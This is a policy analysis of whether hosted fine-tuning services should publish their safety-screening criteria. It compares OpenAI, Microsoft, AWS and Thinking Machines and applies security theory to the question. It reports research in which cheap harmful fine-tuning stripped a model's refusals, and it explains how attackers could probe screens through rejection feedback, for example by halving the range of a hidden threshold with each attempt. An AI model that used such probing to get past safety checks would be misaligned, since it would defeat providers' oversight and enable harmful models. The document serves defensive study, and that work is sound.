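# Whether publishing the details of fine-tuning screening helps attackers evade it

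## What fine-tuning screening is and what a service could reveal about it

Fine-tuning means training an existing large language model further on a small set of examples so that it does a particular job better. Each example usually pairs a prompt with the answer the customer wants. OpenAI's guide for customers, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50.

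Anyone who downloads a model with openly available weights (the numbers that make up the model) can fine-tune it on their own machines, where nobody else sees the data. With a hosted fine-tuning service, the customer uploads a file and the provider runs the training on its own servers. The provider usually serves the finished model too, so the customer sends it questions without holding its weights. Because the provider handles the whole job, it can inspect the data, test the finished model and refuse to continue. This report calls these checks screening.

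*DataShield* (2026), a paper on filtering training data, describes hosted fine-tuning as widely adopted among the main model providers. However, OpenAI closed its self-serve platform to organisations new to fine-tuning in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers in January 2027. Those customers can keep using models they have already tuned until OpenAI retires the base models.

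### Why providers screen

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests before offering them to customers. A customer's fine-tuning is a lighter round of training, and the provider does not repeat the expensive safety training afterwards. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) points out that the provider is implicitly assuming the model will still refuse dangerous requests.

A model's safeguards often don't survive fine-tuning. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarised experiments in which researchers used OpenAI's public service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on just 10 harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The resulting model complied with a broad range of harmful requests, including requests for malware, that the researchers had never trained it to answer. The same work found that ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened the safeguards, though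 by less. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, but *DataShield* was still treating this second problem as unsolved in 2026.

A provider has to worry about customers who submit harmful data by accident as well as those who do it on purpose. *Antibody* (2026), which proposes a defence, includes both in its description of the threat. Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, describe the task as catching as much harm as possible while keeping the service useful to legitimate users. Much of the argument about disclosure concerns the tension between these two goals.

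### One job, from upload to use

Suppose a games company wants a model that spots violent threats in players' chat. Its training file will have to contain many violent threats.

The service first runs the training-data screen, an automatic check of the uploaded examples before any training starts. Typically, a classifier model scores the examples for violence, hate and similar categories, and the service rejects the file if too much of it scores too high. On Azure, according to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the job then fails, the customer receives a message naming the categories at fault, and Microsoft does not charge for the job. This screen could easily block the games company's file. It has blocked at least one real customer, Ayala (2025), whose post on Microsoft's support forum, *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described a refusal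 over violent examples that a classifier project needed.

If the file passes, the provider trains the model, then gives it prompts and grades its answers. Providers run this post-training evaluation because a file with nothing objectionable in it can still produce a model that answers dangerous questions. OpenAI grades models in 13 categories and blocks deployment if the failure rate in any category exceeds its pass threshold.

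Monitoring in use begins when the customer starts using the model. When OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning, it told customers that it keeps running automated safety tests on tuned models and watches for breaches of its usage policies. Other providers promise less. Thinking Machines, which hosts fine-tuning of open-weight models, reserves the right in its *Service Terms of Use* to review customers' content and use, automatically or manually, but accepts no obligation to do so.

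Account checks assess the customer rather than any single job. Under its general safety rules, OpenAI can block an individual user and cut off a whole organisation after repeated violations; at present it may apply the individual blocks to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. This layer gets little attention in arguments about secrecy, and it probably deserves more, because it helps determine how many failed attempts an attacker can make. If rejected uploads count against an account, that number is small; otherwise it is limited only by the attacker's money.

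### Two ways for a screen to be wrong

Each of these checks has two measures of performance: the detection rate, which is the share of malicious jobs it catches, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of legitimate jobs it wrongly flags. A provider can nearly always improve one rate by moving the threshold, but this makes the other worse.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, show how sharply detection can fall when a service tolerates fewer false positives. They built an AI agent that examines a job's training file and the finished model, then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. They ran it 20 times on each of five legitimate jobs and eight malicious ones, all eight of which had passed the existing checks on OpenAI's service. When they flagged every score of 9 or above, the detection rate was 56.2% and the false-positive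 rate 1%. The detection rate fell to 6.2% when they allowed no false positives, and rose only to 60.1% when they allowed a false-positive rate of 5%.

The agent flagged about 90 of 160 audits of malicious jobs when allowed one false alarm in 100, and about 10 of 160 when allowed none. The difference therefore depends on one audit of one legitimate job. This was a small test of a research prototype, on jobs chosen to be hard, so 56.2% is not an estimate of how well a commercial screen performs.

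A false-positive rate of 1% also sounds better than it is. Imagine a service that handles 10,000 jobs a month, 20 of them malicious. With the agent's figures, the screen would catch about 11 of the 20 and would also flag about 100 legitimate customers, so roughly nine out of ten flagged customers would have done nothing wrong. (The job numbers are invented; the arithmetic holds wherever attackers are rare.)

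Egler and colleagues trace some of their false alarms to legitimate jobs that had slightly weakened the model's safeguards. Such a flag is a mistake if the provider is looking for malicious customers, but not if it is looking for unsafe models. Two services could therefore publish the same false-alarm rate while defining false alarms differently.

### How much a provider could disclose

The screening criteria are the categories, definitions, thresholds and classifiers that a screen uses to sort jobs. A provider can publish all, some or none of them. The table lists the possible disclosures from least to most revealing.

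| What the provider discloses | For example | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That a screen exists | Uploaded files undergo a safety check | Expect that a refusal is possible |
| Its stages | One check before training, another before deployment | Know at which point a refusal may come |
| Its categories | Violence, hate, self-harm | See which subjects are sensitive |
| Their definitions | Whether a news report of a killing counts as violence | Guess how a borderline example will fare |
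| Measured error rates | Detection and false-positive rates on a stated test | Compare one service with another |
| Pass thresholds | The share of failed answers that blocks a model | Judge how near a job is to refusal |
| The classifiers themselves | The scoring model, or free access to it | Run the check privately, as often as desired |

The order is rough. Error rates are hard to place in it because they measure how well the screen works and don't directly reveal what it looks for. They would help customers choose between services. An overall rate would give an attacker little to work with, although a rate for each category might show where the screen is weak. A pass threshold may reveal little by itself, even though it sounds sensitive. A limit of, say, 5% failed answers is much less useful to someone who doesn't know which prompts the provider uses or how it grades the replies.

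A service can also disclose a lot about one part of its screening and very little about another. OpenAI offers developers a moderation classifier, and has published its category definitions, an outline of how the training data was assembled, performance figures and a labelled test dataset. In 2023 OpenAI announced that uploaded fine-tuning data went through this classifier and then through a second system built on GPT-4. Customers could test the classifier themselves, but knew little about the second system beyond its existence. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that the fine-tuning service rejected a dataset in which the public classifier had flagged almost nothing. Forum complaints come from people with a grievance, so they can't show how common this is.

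### Documents, feedback and audience

People who call a screen "secret" or "transparent" often mean different things. Some are referring to the documents a provider publishes, which are the same for every reader, customer or not. Others are referring to the feedback a customer gets about their own job after the provider rejects it.

Messages about files that fail screening vary in how much they reveal. Microsoft's published sample message lists only the harm types that a file has triggered. The message Ayala received included a count of 70 beside the word "violence" and a field for the line numbers of sample offending examples. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked*, another complaint on OpenAI's forum, was told only that the training file was unsafe.

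Feedback matters to the security argument because probing depends on it. Probing means learning how a screen behaves by submitting material and observing what the service accepts. Even a yes or no reveals some information, and a message with categories, counts and line numbers reveals much more. A provider that publishes almost nothing could therefore still reveal a lot through its rejections to anyone willing to pay for repeated attempts. A provider could also publish full definitions but tell rejected customers nothing. What a prober learns can also become outdated. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that the same dataset and settings that had once produced a passing model later produced a failing one, and a reply in the thread refers to an update by OpenAI.

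A provider can withhold information from the public but share it with a regulator, an outside auditor or a body of competing firms, on condition that they don't publish it. This is called confidential disclosure. The question of whether a provider should reveal its thresholds therefore has to specify to whom. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes the same approach in computer security, where openness has never required publishing every detail to everyone.

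### What the two sides claim

The case for withholding details is that an attacker who doesn't know how a screen works must spend time and money finding out, and may lose accounts if the provider closes them. Hall and colleagues criticize secrecy but accept, as a limited technical point, that when a well-built system is also hidden, attackers must first work out what they are facing. Publication would spare them that part of the work. If they had the classifier itself, they could rehearse in private, without being monitored or having failed uploads count against them. A provider also can't take a publication back, although it can change the screen afterwards. And if even a purpose-built detector misses over 40% of hard cases at a tolerable rate of false alarms, a defender might reasonably want any extra obstacle that secrecy provides.

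Supporters of publication reply that determined attackers learn the details anyway. They can open an account, submit files and adjust after each refusal, which makes them what researchers call adaptive attackers. The eight malicious jobs in the test by Egler and colleagues used methods from published research, and they got through even though OpenAI does not publish its pass thresholds. Supporters also argue that secrecy harms everyone else more than attackers, because the games company cannot tell how to fix its file, researchers cannot compare two services, and the public has to trust what a provider says. Secrecy may also make the screening worse. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) collects long-standing arguments from computer security, including that outside scrutiny finds faults sooner and that owners grow careless when nobody can look. These arguments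 go back to Kerckhoffs's principle of 1883, that a system should not depend on its design staying secret.

Both sides can be right about the facts they cite. Details do help attackers, and attackers do learn details without help. The disagreement is over an amount, namely the extra success that disclosure gives an attacker beyond what probing already gives:

extra success = (success rate with probing and disclosure) − (success rate with probing alone)

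Suppose an attacker with a fixed budget would succeed 5% of the time knowing nothing about the screening, 40% of the time after probing it, and 45% of the time after probing it and reading a published threshold. (These figures are made up.) Publication adds only 5 percentage points to what the attacker could achieve by probing, so blaming it for the full 40-point increase would overstate its harm. If the service gave no feedback and closed accounts quickly, probing might raise the success rate to only 10%, and the same publication could then add far more.

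How much publication helps an attacker depends on the level of disclosure, the feedback the attacker gets, the consequences of a failed attempt and the attacker's patience. Someone who gives up after one refusal never probes the screening, so a published document might help that person more than it helps a well-funded group. Publication could also let attackers achieve the same success with fewer attempts. Over a longer period, it could make evasion harder if it led outsiders to report faults that the provider then fixed.

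The effect of disclosure is hard to measure because a service either discloses a detail at a given time or doesn't, and nobody can observe how the same attackers would have fared in the other case. Park and Park suggest that this difficulty may explain why, to their knowledge, there is no rigorous empirical study of the arguments against secrecy in computer security generally.

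## What fine-tuning services publish and what they withhold

How much an attacker could gain from fuller publication depends on what the companies have already published. Their customer documentation is the best evidence of this, though it varies a lot in detail and some of it is old.

### OpenAI

OpenAI describes its post-training evaluation in the same guide that tells customers how to prepare a file. The company names all 13 of the evaluation's categories and defines nine of them in a sentence or two each. Violence, for instance, means "content that depicts death, violence, or physical injury". For the other four (advice, propaganda, sensitive and highly sensitive), it says little more than that the material violates its policies. A reader can't tell whether "advice" covers medical questions, legal questions or something else.

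Each category has its own "predefined pass threshold", but OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds, the test prompts, the number of prompts or the grading method.

The number of prompts in a screening test affects how often a model fails by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that the limit is 5% bad answers and a customer's model gives a bad answer 4% of the time. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the model would fail about one time in 20. In a test of 20 prompts, where two bad answers are enough to fail, it would fail about one time in five. A customer or attacker who knew the threshold but not the number of prompts still couldn't predict the result very well, and a researcher couldn't use the threshold to compare two services.

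When a fine-tuned model fails safety checks, OpenAI tells the customer which categories it failed. Under the heading "How to pass safety checks", OpenAI suggests using those results to decide what to retrain. Legitimate customers need this help, but attackers who probe the screening rely on the same kind of feedback.

The guide doesn't cover the training-data screen. Apart from the 2023 announcement, the main public evidence about it is the message customers receive when the screen rejects a file. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* quoted one that gave two possible reasons without specifying which applied: the file contained "too many examples" that violated OpenAI's usage policies, or it was an attempt to make a model produce violating answers. The words "too many" suggest that the screen tolerates a few bad examples, so it presumably has a threshold of its own.

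OpenAI discloses much more about its public moderation classifier. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines 13 categories and gives a performance score for each. OpenAI also uses 13 categories after fine-tuning, and nine of them appear in both lists with identical definitions. The other four fine-tuning categories are the only ones that OpenAI leaves almost undefined, so customers have neither a usable definition nor a public classifier for them.

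The scores run from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, where 1 is perfect. They combine the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags with the share of flagged texts that are harmful. Each score summarises performance across all possible thresholds, so it doesn't show how many legitimate examples the classifier would flag at any particular setting. The scores also depend on how common each kind of harm is in the test data, so a lower score doesn't always mean a weaker classifier. The document dates from June 2026, but OpenAI ran the tests on datasets available in September 2024.

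It is unclear whether the training-data screen still uses a public classifier. OpenAI withdrew its older text-only moderation models in October 2025 and recommended the newer one, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired products. The screen that OpenAI described in 2023 has probably changed since then.

Neither OpenAI's account rules nor its guide to supervised fine-tuning makes clear whether OpenAI would warn and then cut off a customer who keeps uploading harmful training files. Under the account rules, OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly reaches a high level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5. But the fine-tuning guide lists only three models, all versions of GPT-4.1.

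### Microsoft

Microsoft screens for the same four categories before and after training: violence, sexual content, self-harm, and what it calls hate and fairness. It also directs customers to their definitions. Before training, a file fails if it contains harmful content above a "specified severity level", but the page doesn't give the level. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and blocks deployment if harmful answers exceed "an acceptable rate", which the page doesn't give either. In both cases, Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure.

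Customers can't change these thresholds, even if Microsoft lets them adjust the separate filters that check prompts and answers once a model is in use. Ayala's organisation had that permission, and the service still rejected its training file.

Microsoft publishes default severity thresholds for the filters on models in use but not for its fine-tuning screening, which covers some of the same harms. Its documentation from July 2025 describes the filters as configurable, and Microsoft's table of default settings has a column for the severity threshold. Besides the four harm categories, the filters cover protected material and attempts to hijack a model through its prompts.

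Microsoft also sells a classifier, described in *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users*, that scores text and images for the severity of hate, violence, sexual and self-harm content. The company says it based its fine-tuning checks on the content filtering in its Azure OpenAI service, where this product originated. That suggests the fine-tuning screen and the product are related, but Microsoft doesn't say that they use the same model.

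According to its fine-tuning page, Microsoft doesn't charge for a training run if the finished model fails its evaluation. A customer can therefore learn the result of a failed attempt without paying for the training. The page also states that the service keeps only the final verdict, deployable or not deployable, and doesn't store the training data in connection with the checks. This protects customers' privacy, but it could make it hard for anyone, including Microsoft, to review past refusals and work out how many were mistakes.

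The page is undated, but it calls GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 the most advanced models customers can tune, which suggests Microsoft wrote it before GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025. The categories or procedures may have changed since.

### AWS and Thinking Machines Lab

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from several developers through its Bedrock service and lets customers fine-tune some of them. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that automated classifiers assign a type of harm and a level of confidence to customers' inputs and models' outputs, and that AWS "may" also run these classifiers on fine-tuned models. The document gives incitement to violence as an example of harmful content but doesn't list the categories or thresholds AWS uses.

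AWS says customers may have to pay for a failed fine-tuning job if automated tests find that the model's answers conflict with the original developer's licence terms or policies. This is the clearest sign that AWS tests tuned models. Because AWS, unlike Microsoft, may charge for these failures, a published threshold might save an attacker more money on Bedrock than on Azure by reducing the number of failed attempts.

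AWS also says it may share measurements from its classifiers with the companies whose models it hosts, though not customers' prompts or the models' answers. This is a limited example of a provider giving outsiders information that it withholds from the public, because the measurements are results of monitoring and AWS doesn't say that it shares the criteria.

Thinking Machines Lab, which runs the fine-tuning platform Tinker, has a *Model Acceptable Use Policy* for the models that the company itself releases. The policy lists prohibited uses under 12 headings, from child safety to unlicensed professional advice, and is much more detailed than Microsoft's four category names. However, it does not describe how the company detects violations. It also forbids customers to circumvent protective measures in the models, but it does not describe those measures.

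A detailed policy like this one doesn't disclose the screening criteria, because a service could ban 50 uses and check for three of them, or for none.

### The four companies compared

The table classifies each company by the levels of disclosure set out in the previous section. It leaves out some companies, including Google.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft | AWS | Thinking Machines Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
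| Main document and date | Fine-tuning guide, undated, online in June 2026 | Safety evaluation page, undated, probably before April 2025 | Abuse detection page, undated, online in June 2026 | Acceptable use policy, 15 July 2026 |
| That a screen exists | Yes | Yes | Yes, for tuned models | No |
| Its stages | After training only | Before and after training | Implied, after training | No |
| Its categories | 13, for the check after training | Four, for both checks | One example | No, only prohibited uses |
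| Their definitions | Nine of the 13 | Yes, on a linked page | No | No |
| Measured error rates of the screen | No | No | No | No |
| Pass thresholds | No | No | No | No |
| The classifiers | A free moderation model, current role in screening unclear | A related product on sale, link to screening unclear | No | No |
| What a rejected customer learns | Failed categories after training; a general message before it | Failed categories at both stages | Not stated | Not stated |

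None of the four companies publishes error rates. Microsoft and OpenAI publish most of the items earlier in the list, so they mainly have to decide whether to add error rates, thresholds and details of the classifiers. AWS and Thinking Machines Lab could publish much more without disclosing any of those. Someone who argues for "more transparency" at AWS might only want a list of categories, which Microsoft has already published for its own service.

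A company may use a screen even if its cell for that screen is empty. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, may check every file that customers upload to Tinker. A company can also describe a weak check in great detail, so a full column isn't proof of good screening.

### Reasons for withholding

None of the four companies explains in these documents why it keeps its thresholds private. OpenAI comes closest when it says, in its general guide to safety checks, that its enforcement criteria may change as usage evolves and new models come out. That could explain why a company would avoid committing to a published number. But OpenAI doesn't offer it as a reason for secrecy, and the remark is about blocking users, not judging fine-tuning jobs.

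Developer guides seldom give reasons for this sort of choice, so the lack of a reason doesn't reveal much about motives. Any explanation is a guess. A company might fear helping attackers. It might also want to adjust a threshold without announcing it, avoid arguments with customers who narrowly fail, or keep competitors from seeing how its checks perform. Or it might never have considered the matter.

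Security would explain why companies withhold thresholds and test prompts, which could help attackers, but it doesn't explain very well why no company in the table publishes an overall error rate. Perhaps no company has measured its error rate well enough to defend the figure, because that requires a large set of jobs correctly labelled as malicious or legitimate.

Microsoft publishes its filter thresholds for models in use, which raises a similar doubt about whether it needs to withhold thresholds for fine-tuning. One possible explanation is that a prompt that gets past a filter yields one harmful answer, whereas a training job that gets past a screen yields a model that could produce many, though the filters on a model in use may still catch some of them. Another is that customers need to know the settings of a filter they are allowed to adjust. Both explanations are reasonable, but Microsoft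 gives neither in its documentation.

### The services that remain

OpenAI has the most detailed list of categories in the table, but it is closing its fine-tuning service in three steps. It excluded newcomers on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days have also been unable to start new jobs. The remaining customers will be unable to start them from 6 January 2027. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in its notice.

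OpenAI will switch off existing tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano even sooner, on 23 October 2026. Monitoring the use of the remaining tuned models will still matter after January. The thresholds of OpenAI's self-serve screen will matter much less, because nobody will be able to submit a job to it. Seeing them would then help an attacker only if another service used similar thresholds.

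Microsoft still offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models. In a Microsoft blog post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) told existing customers that they could keep training those two models and said that hundreds of customers were using tuned versions. An unofficial copy of Microsoft's fine-tuning guide from April 2026 also lists the GPT-4.1 models, o4-mini and, for selected customers, GPT-5. Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models, offers tuning of those as well.

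Microsoft has been adding open-weight models too. *Fine-tuning at Ignite 2025* (AliciaFrame, 2025) announced a wider choice of them and a class of training at half the usual price. The unofficial guide lists four, from Mistral, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI. Microsoft's page on safety evaluation names only GPT models, so it is uncertain whether the open-weight models go through the same checks.

Publishing screening criteria risks less for open-weight models than for closed ones. An attacker can train an open-weight model privately, so a host's screening stops only people who lack the equipment or skill to do that. Customers can fine-tune a closed model only through a host, and the host's checks are the only screening of their training files. Among the services still open to customers, the security case for secrecy is therefore strongest where Microsoft tunes OpenAI's closed models, and where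 AWS tunes any model whose developer hasn't released the weights.

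## What theory predicts when a screen's rules are hidden or published

The best-known rule about secrecy in security is one of six requirements for a military cipher that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs listed in 1883. Now called Kerckhoffs's principle, it says that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. Armies lose equipment, and soldiers change sides. A single theft can force an army that relies on a secret design to replace everything, while an army that relies only on a secret key just has to issue a new key.

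Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, later stated the idea as a maxim, "The enemy knows the system being used." Hall and colleagues see this as the link between openness and provable security. A mathematician who assumes the enemy knows the full design has to show that the key alone is enough to keep the system secure. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the same thinking to computers as the principle of open design. They argued that a protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, not on attackers' ignorance of how it works.

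Every version of the rule still requires the key to be secret. Applying the rule to fine-tuning means deciding which parts of a screen are the design and which are the key.

### Is a pass threshold like a key?

A pass threshold has two of the qualities that make a cryptographic key worth hiding, since few people need to know it and the provider can change it without retraining the classifier.

A secret screening threshold is much easier to guess than an encryption key. A typical key is one of 2^128 possible values, and a wrong guess rules out only one of them. A threshold on a scale from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, has about 100 possible values. Each acceptance or refusal also shows whether the threshold is above or below the submitted file's score, which can rule out half of the remaining values.

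A hidden threshold is more like a bank card's PIN, which has only 10,000 possible values and is protected because the cash machine keeps the card after a few wrong tries. Three guesses have a 3 in 10,000 chance of finding a random PIN, whereas three well-chosen questions narrow a threshold to an eighth of its possible range, because each answer halves it. A threshold is therefore a weaker secret than a PIN and depends even more on a limit on tries.

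The hidden test prompts in a post-training evaluation resemble a cryptographic key, because a provider can draw them from an enormous range of questions and replace them regularly, and a pass or fail verdict reveals little about any single prompt. Keeping them secret still doesn't help with a subject that none of the prompts cover.

The definitions and the classifier are part of the design, because they are slow and expensive to replace. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a provider should build them so that the screen would still work if attackers had copies. The principle is about how to build a system, so it doesn't imply that a provider whose screen misses some harmful data should publish the design now. Cryptographers can give strong reasons to think that a good cipher will stay secure when everyone knows how it works, but nobody can yet do the same for a classifier that detects harmful training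 data.

Hall and colleagues accept that secrecy can slow an attacker down, but they consider relying on it risky and say it can give the owner a false sense of security. A provider can test its own reliance on secrecy by asking how far its detection rate would fall if the screening criteria leaked. Secrecy is an extra layer if the rate would fall only a little, but it is the main protection if most of the detection rate would be lost. In that case, a disgruntled employee could quickly remove the main protection by leaking the criteria.

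### First attacks and repeated attacks

Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief privacy adviser to the Clinton administration, argued in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) that whether disclosure improves security depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The computer experts' slogan "there is no security through obscurity" is therefore right under some conditions, and the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships" is right under others.

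| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain: publishing makes little difference to security | Open source: publish |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell the defenders and try not to tell the attackers |

How well secrecy works depends largely on whether attackers can try again. Swire's 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, illustrates this with a pit covered in leaves. A trespasser who doesn't know about the pit may well fall in. Anyone who survives will walk around it the next time and can tell friends where it is, so hiding the pit fails against repeated attacks. Swire thought that secrecy does less for firewalls, mass-market software and encryption than for an army base, because attackers can try repeatedly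 with little effort.

Swire contrasted the pit with a hidden camera, which an intruder can walk past many times without noticing. In his later article, he used the letter L for the amount an attacker learns from each attack. Secrecy is more useful when L is small. But he ranked L only as high or low. When *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) reviewed the article, Swire agreed in a reply on the blog that L is often hard to estimate.

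Swire's model gives a provider more reason to hide how it monitors accounts than to hide the rules of its training-data screen. When a service rejects a file and names the category at fault, the attacker learns something about the rules, much as an intruder learns where a pit is by falling in. Quietly marking an account for review is more like filming an intruder with a hidden camera, because the attacker learns nothing from it, at least until the service closes the account.

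Fine-tuning services don't fully fit either the military or the open-source model. Customers can submit files repeatedly, which favours openness. But Swire also found that disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many independent users, nobody can contact the friendly ones privately, and nobody has the authority to make them all install a fix. A provider runs its own screen and can change it for every customer at once, so it doesn't need to announce a weakness to get it fixed. Outsiders' advice could still improve the screen, and other providers might learn from it, but one of the strongest reasons for openness in ordinary software mostly doesn't apply here.

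The provider also controls access. In a mailing-list exchange, the security specialist Dave Aitel objected that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. Swire replied that this may not be true of software running on someone else's system, where the attacker lacks continuous access (quoted in Aitel, 2004, *Re: Security & Obscurity*). Hosted fine-tuning is software of this kind, so whether an attack on it counts as a first attack or a repeated one depends largely on the provider's account rules.

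Defenders can also restore the conditions of a first attack by changing their defenses. Swire imagined a defender who fills in old pits and digs new ones at unpredictable times, so attackers can't rely on what they learned before. A provider could move its thresholds in the same way, but this would burden legitimate customers, because a dataset that passed in March might fail in April for no reason they could see. Small changes would also achieve little, because an attacker doesn't need to find the exact threshold, only a score that passes comfortably.

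Swire's model counts only effects on security. The games company that wants to repair its rejected file isn't a defender in his sense, so the table leaves out its gain from clearer rules. A company may also keep information secret to stop rivals from using it. The model omits this commercial motive, which Swire took up in a follow-up article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*.

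### A contest between attackers and honest researchers

Part of the case for openness is that outsiders will find faults and report them. That only works if honest people look for faults and find them before attackers do. Park and Park model this race as a game. They call their work the first rigorous model of security by obscurity, although *Gaming Security by Obscurity* (2011) had already examined whether a defender could gain by studying an attacker's queries and adapting to them.

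In the game, every system contains flaws, and each player chooses one system to examine, or none. Honest players would report a flaw, while malicious ones would exploit or sell it. Examining a closed system takes initial effort that an open one doesn't, because the player first has to work out what the owner has hidden.

Whoever finds a flaw first wins the system and collects a prize. Malicious players tend to have larger prizes. Park and Park base this on earlier research into honest hackers, who mostly earn reputation and modest rewards, while a serious flaw can sell for a fortune. When several players examine the same system, their chances depend on skill:

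chance that a player wins = that player's weight ÷ total weight of everyone examining the system

More skilled players have greater weight. Skill is distributed the same way among honest and malicious players, so any difference in the results comes from the prizes.

A simplified case with one attacker and one honest researcher shows the mechanism. The attacker's prize is 10, the researcher's is 4, and each knows who the other is. They are equally skilled, so if they choose the same system, each wins it half the time. The open system is free to examine, and the closed one costs 3. The table gives each player's average gain after costs.

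| | Researcher chooses open | Researcher chooses closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker chooses open** | Attacker 5, researcher 2 | Attacker 10, researcher 1 |
| **Attacker chooses closed** | Attacker 7, researcher 4 | Attacker 2, researcher −1 |

The researcher does better with the open system whatever the attacker does. The attacker can predict this and chooses the closed system, because having it alone brings a gain of 7, while sharing the open one brings 5. Secrecy therefore keeps out the researcher, who finds and reports the flaw in the open system, but not the attacker, who finds and exploits the flaw in the closed one.

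If the entry cost rises to 6, the attacker gains only 4 from having the closed system alone and prefers to share the open one for a gain of 5. Nobody then examines the closed system, so enough secrecy does deter attackers. The attacker's choice changes at an entry cost of 5, half the prize. This matches Park and Park's assumption, in proving their result for the simplest version of the game, that the malicious prize is at least twice the entry cost.

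If the cost is below 2, the players could also settle on the opposite arrangement, with the researcher in the closed system and the attacker in the open one, and neither would want to switch. So in this small example, secrecy reliably does harm only when the cost is between 2 and 5.

Park and Park's main results concern many players who don't know each other's motives. If someone finds a flaw, that person is more likely to be honest in the open system than in the closed one. With enough players, an honest player is also more likely overall to win the open system than the closed one. A malicious player is more likely overall to win the closed system, provided that very large prizes are sufficiently more common among malicious players. They prove similar results for any number of systems.

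The result can hold with a small number of players. Park and Park calculated cautious upper limits on the number needed when a fifth of players are malicious. When malicious players valued the prize twice as much as honest ones on average, an expected 28 players were enough in every setting tried. When the average prizes were nearly equal, at 2 and 1.9, the limit ranged from 15 to 4,303 players. The result is therefore robust only if misuse is worth much more to attackers than honest research is to researchers.

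These larger versions of the game also leave little room for deterrence, because Park and Park give some players prizes that are very large compared with the entry cost. Somebody still finds the closed system worth examining, however secretive the owner is. That seems reasonable for a bank's software but is less obviously true of fine-tuning, because an attacker could train an open-weight model in private. Beating a provider's screen is worth only as much as the closed model's advantage over the best open-weight alternative, minus what the attacker would spend to run that alternative.

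### Where the game fits screening and where it doesn't

As Park and Park use the term, an "open" system may include a promise not to sue researchers, or payments for reporting flaws, as well as published documents. A provider that published its definitions and thresholds but banned customers from testing the screen would be only partly open. Publication would save attackers time, but honest researchers who tested the screen would still risk losing their accounts.

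In the simplified game, partly opening a system could help the attacker but not the researcher. Suppose a closed system takes 6 units of effort to examine, and neither player examines it. The owner then publishes some documents, which reduces the effort to 3 for both. The attacker now examines the system, but the researcher still doesn't. If the owner had made examination effortless, both players would have found the two systems equally attractive. Park and Park's argument supports fully open systems over moderately closed ones, but it does not, in general, support partly opening a very closed one.

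Park and Park's proof also requires that at least some honest players can examine open systems at no cost, and it is doubtful that a hosted screen could ever meet that condition. If everyone faces even a small cost, the result doesn't automatically follow, though they give reasons to expect it to hold in practice. However good the documents are, a researcher who wants to test a hosted screen normally has to run jobs and put an account at risk. Only publishing the classifier itself would come close to removing that cost.

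Park and Park's game ends when somebody finds a flaw, so it doesn't cover the repair. They count a system as more secure when an honest player is more likely to find the flaw first, because that player's report should lead to a fix. Software companies can often fix a bug by changing a few lines of code, but a provider that learns its screen misses a type of harmful file may have to retrain a classifier, at the risk of more false positives. Hall and colleagues cite a similar warning from the security expert Bruce Schneier that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly.

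In the test by Egler and colleagues, malicious jobs got past OpenAI's checks, which gives some reason to worry about this. The jobs used methods that honest researchers had already published, but publication hadn't been enough to get the weaknesses fixed.

Park and Park note that AI tools now find software flaws faster than people can repair them. They expect this to strengthen their result if it discourages honest players, who want flaws fixed. But a growing backlog also makes an honest player's win less valuable. If the owner never repairs a flaw, it matters much less who found it first, and reporting it publicly could make things worse.

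The game is more relevant to definitions and classifiers than to thresholds. An outsider might notice that a definition or classifier leaves out a whole kind of harm. But a threshold isn't a flaw in the game's sense, because a researcher can't report that the limit is 5% and ask the provider to repair it.

### Customers who adapt to the rules

The players in Park and Park's game look for flaws, but most customers of a fine-tuning service only want their job to pass. Machine learning researchers study this situation as strategic classification, in which people can change what they submit once they have some idea of the rule used to classify them.

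The standard example is a bank that decides on loans. Applicants know that certain habits improve their score, so some open extra credit cards even though this doesn't make them more likely to repay. The bank expects this and raises its pass mark. Suppose it wants to lend to people with a true score of at least 50, and applicants can add up to 20 points before the effort stops being worthwhile. If the bank publishes a pass mark of 70, everyone with a true score of 50 or more can reach it, and nobody else can.

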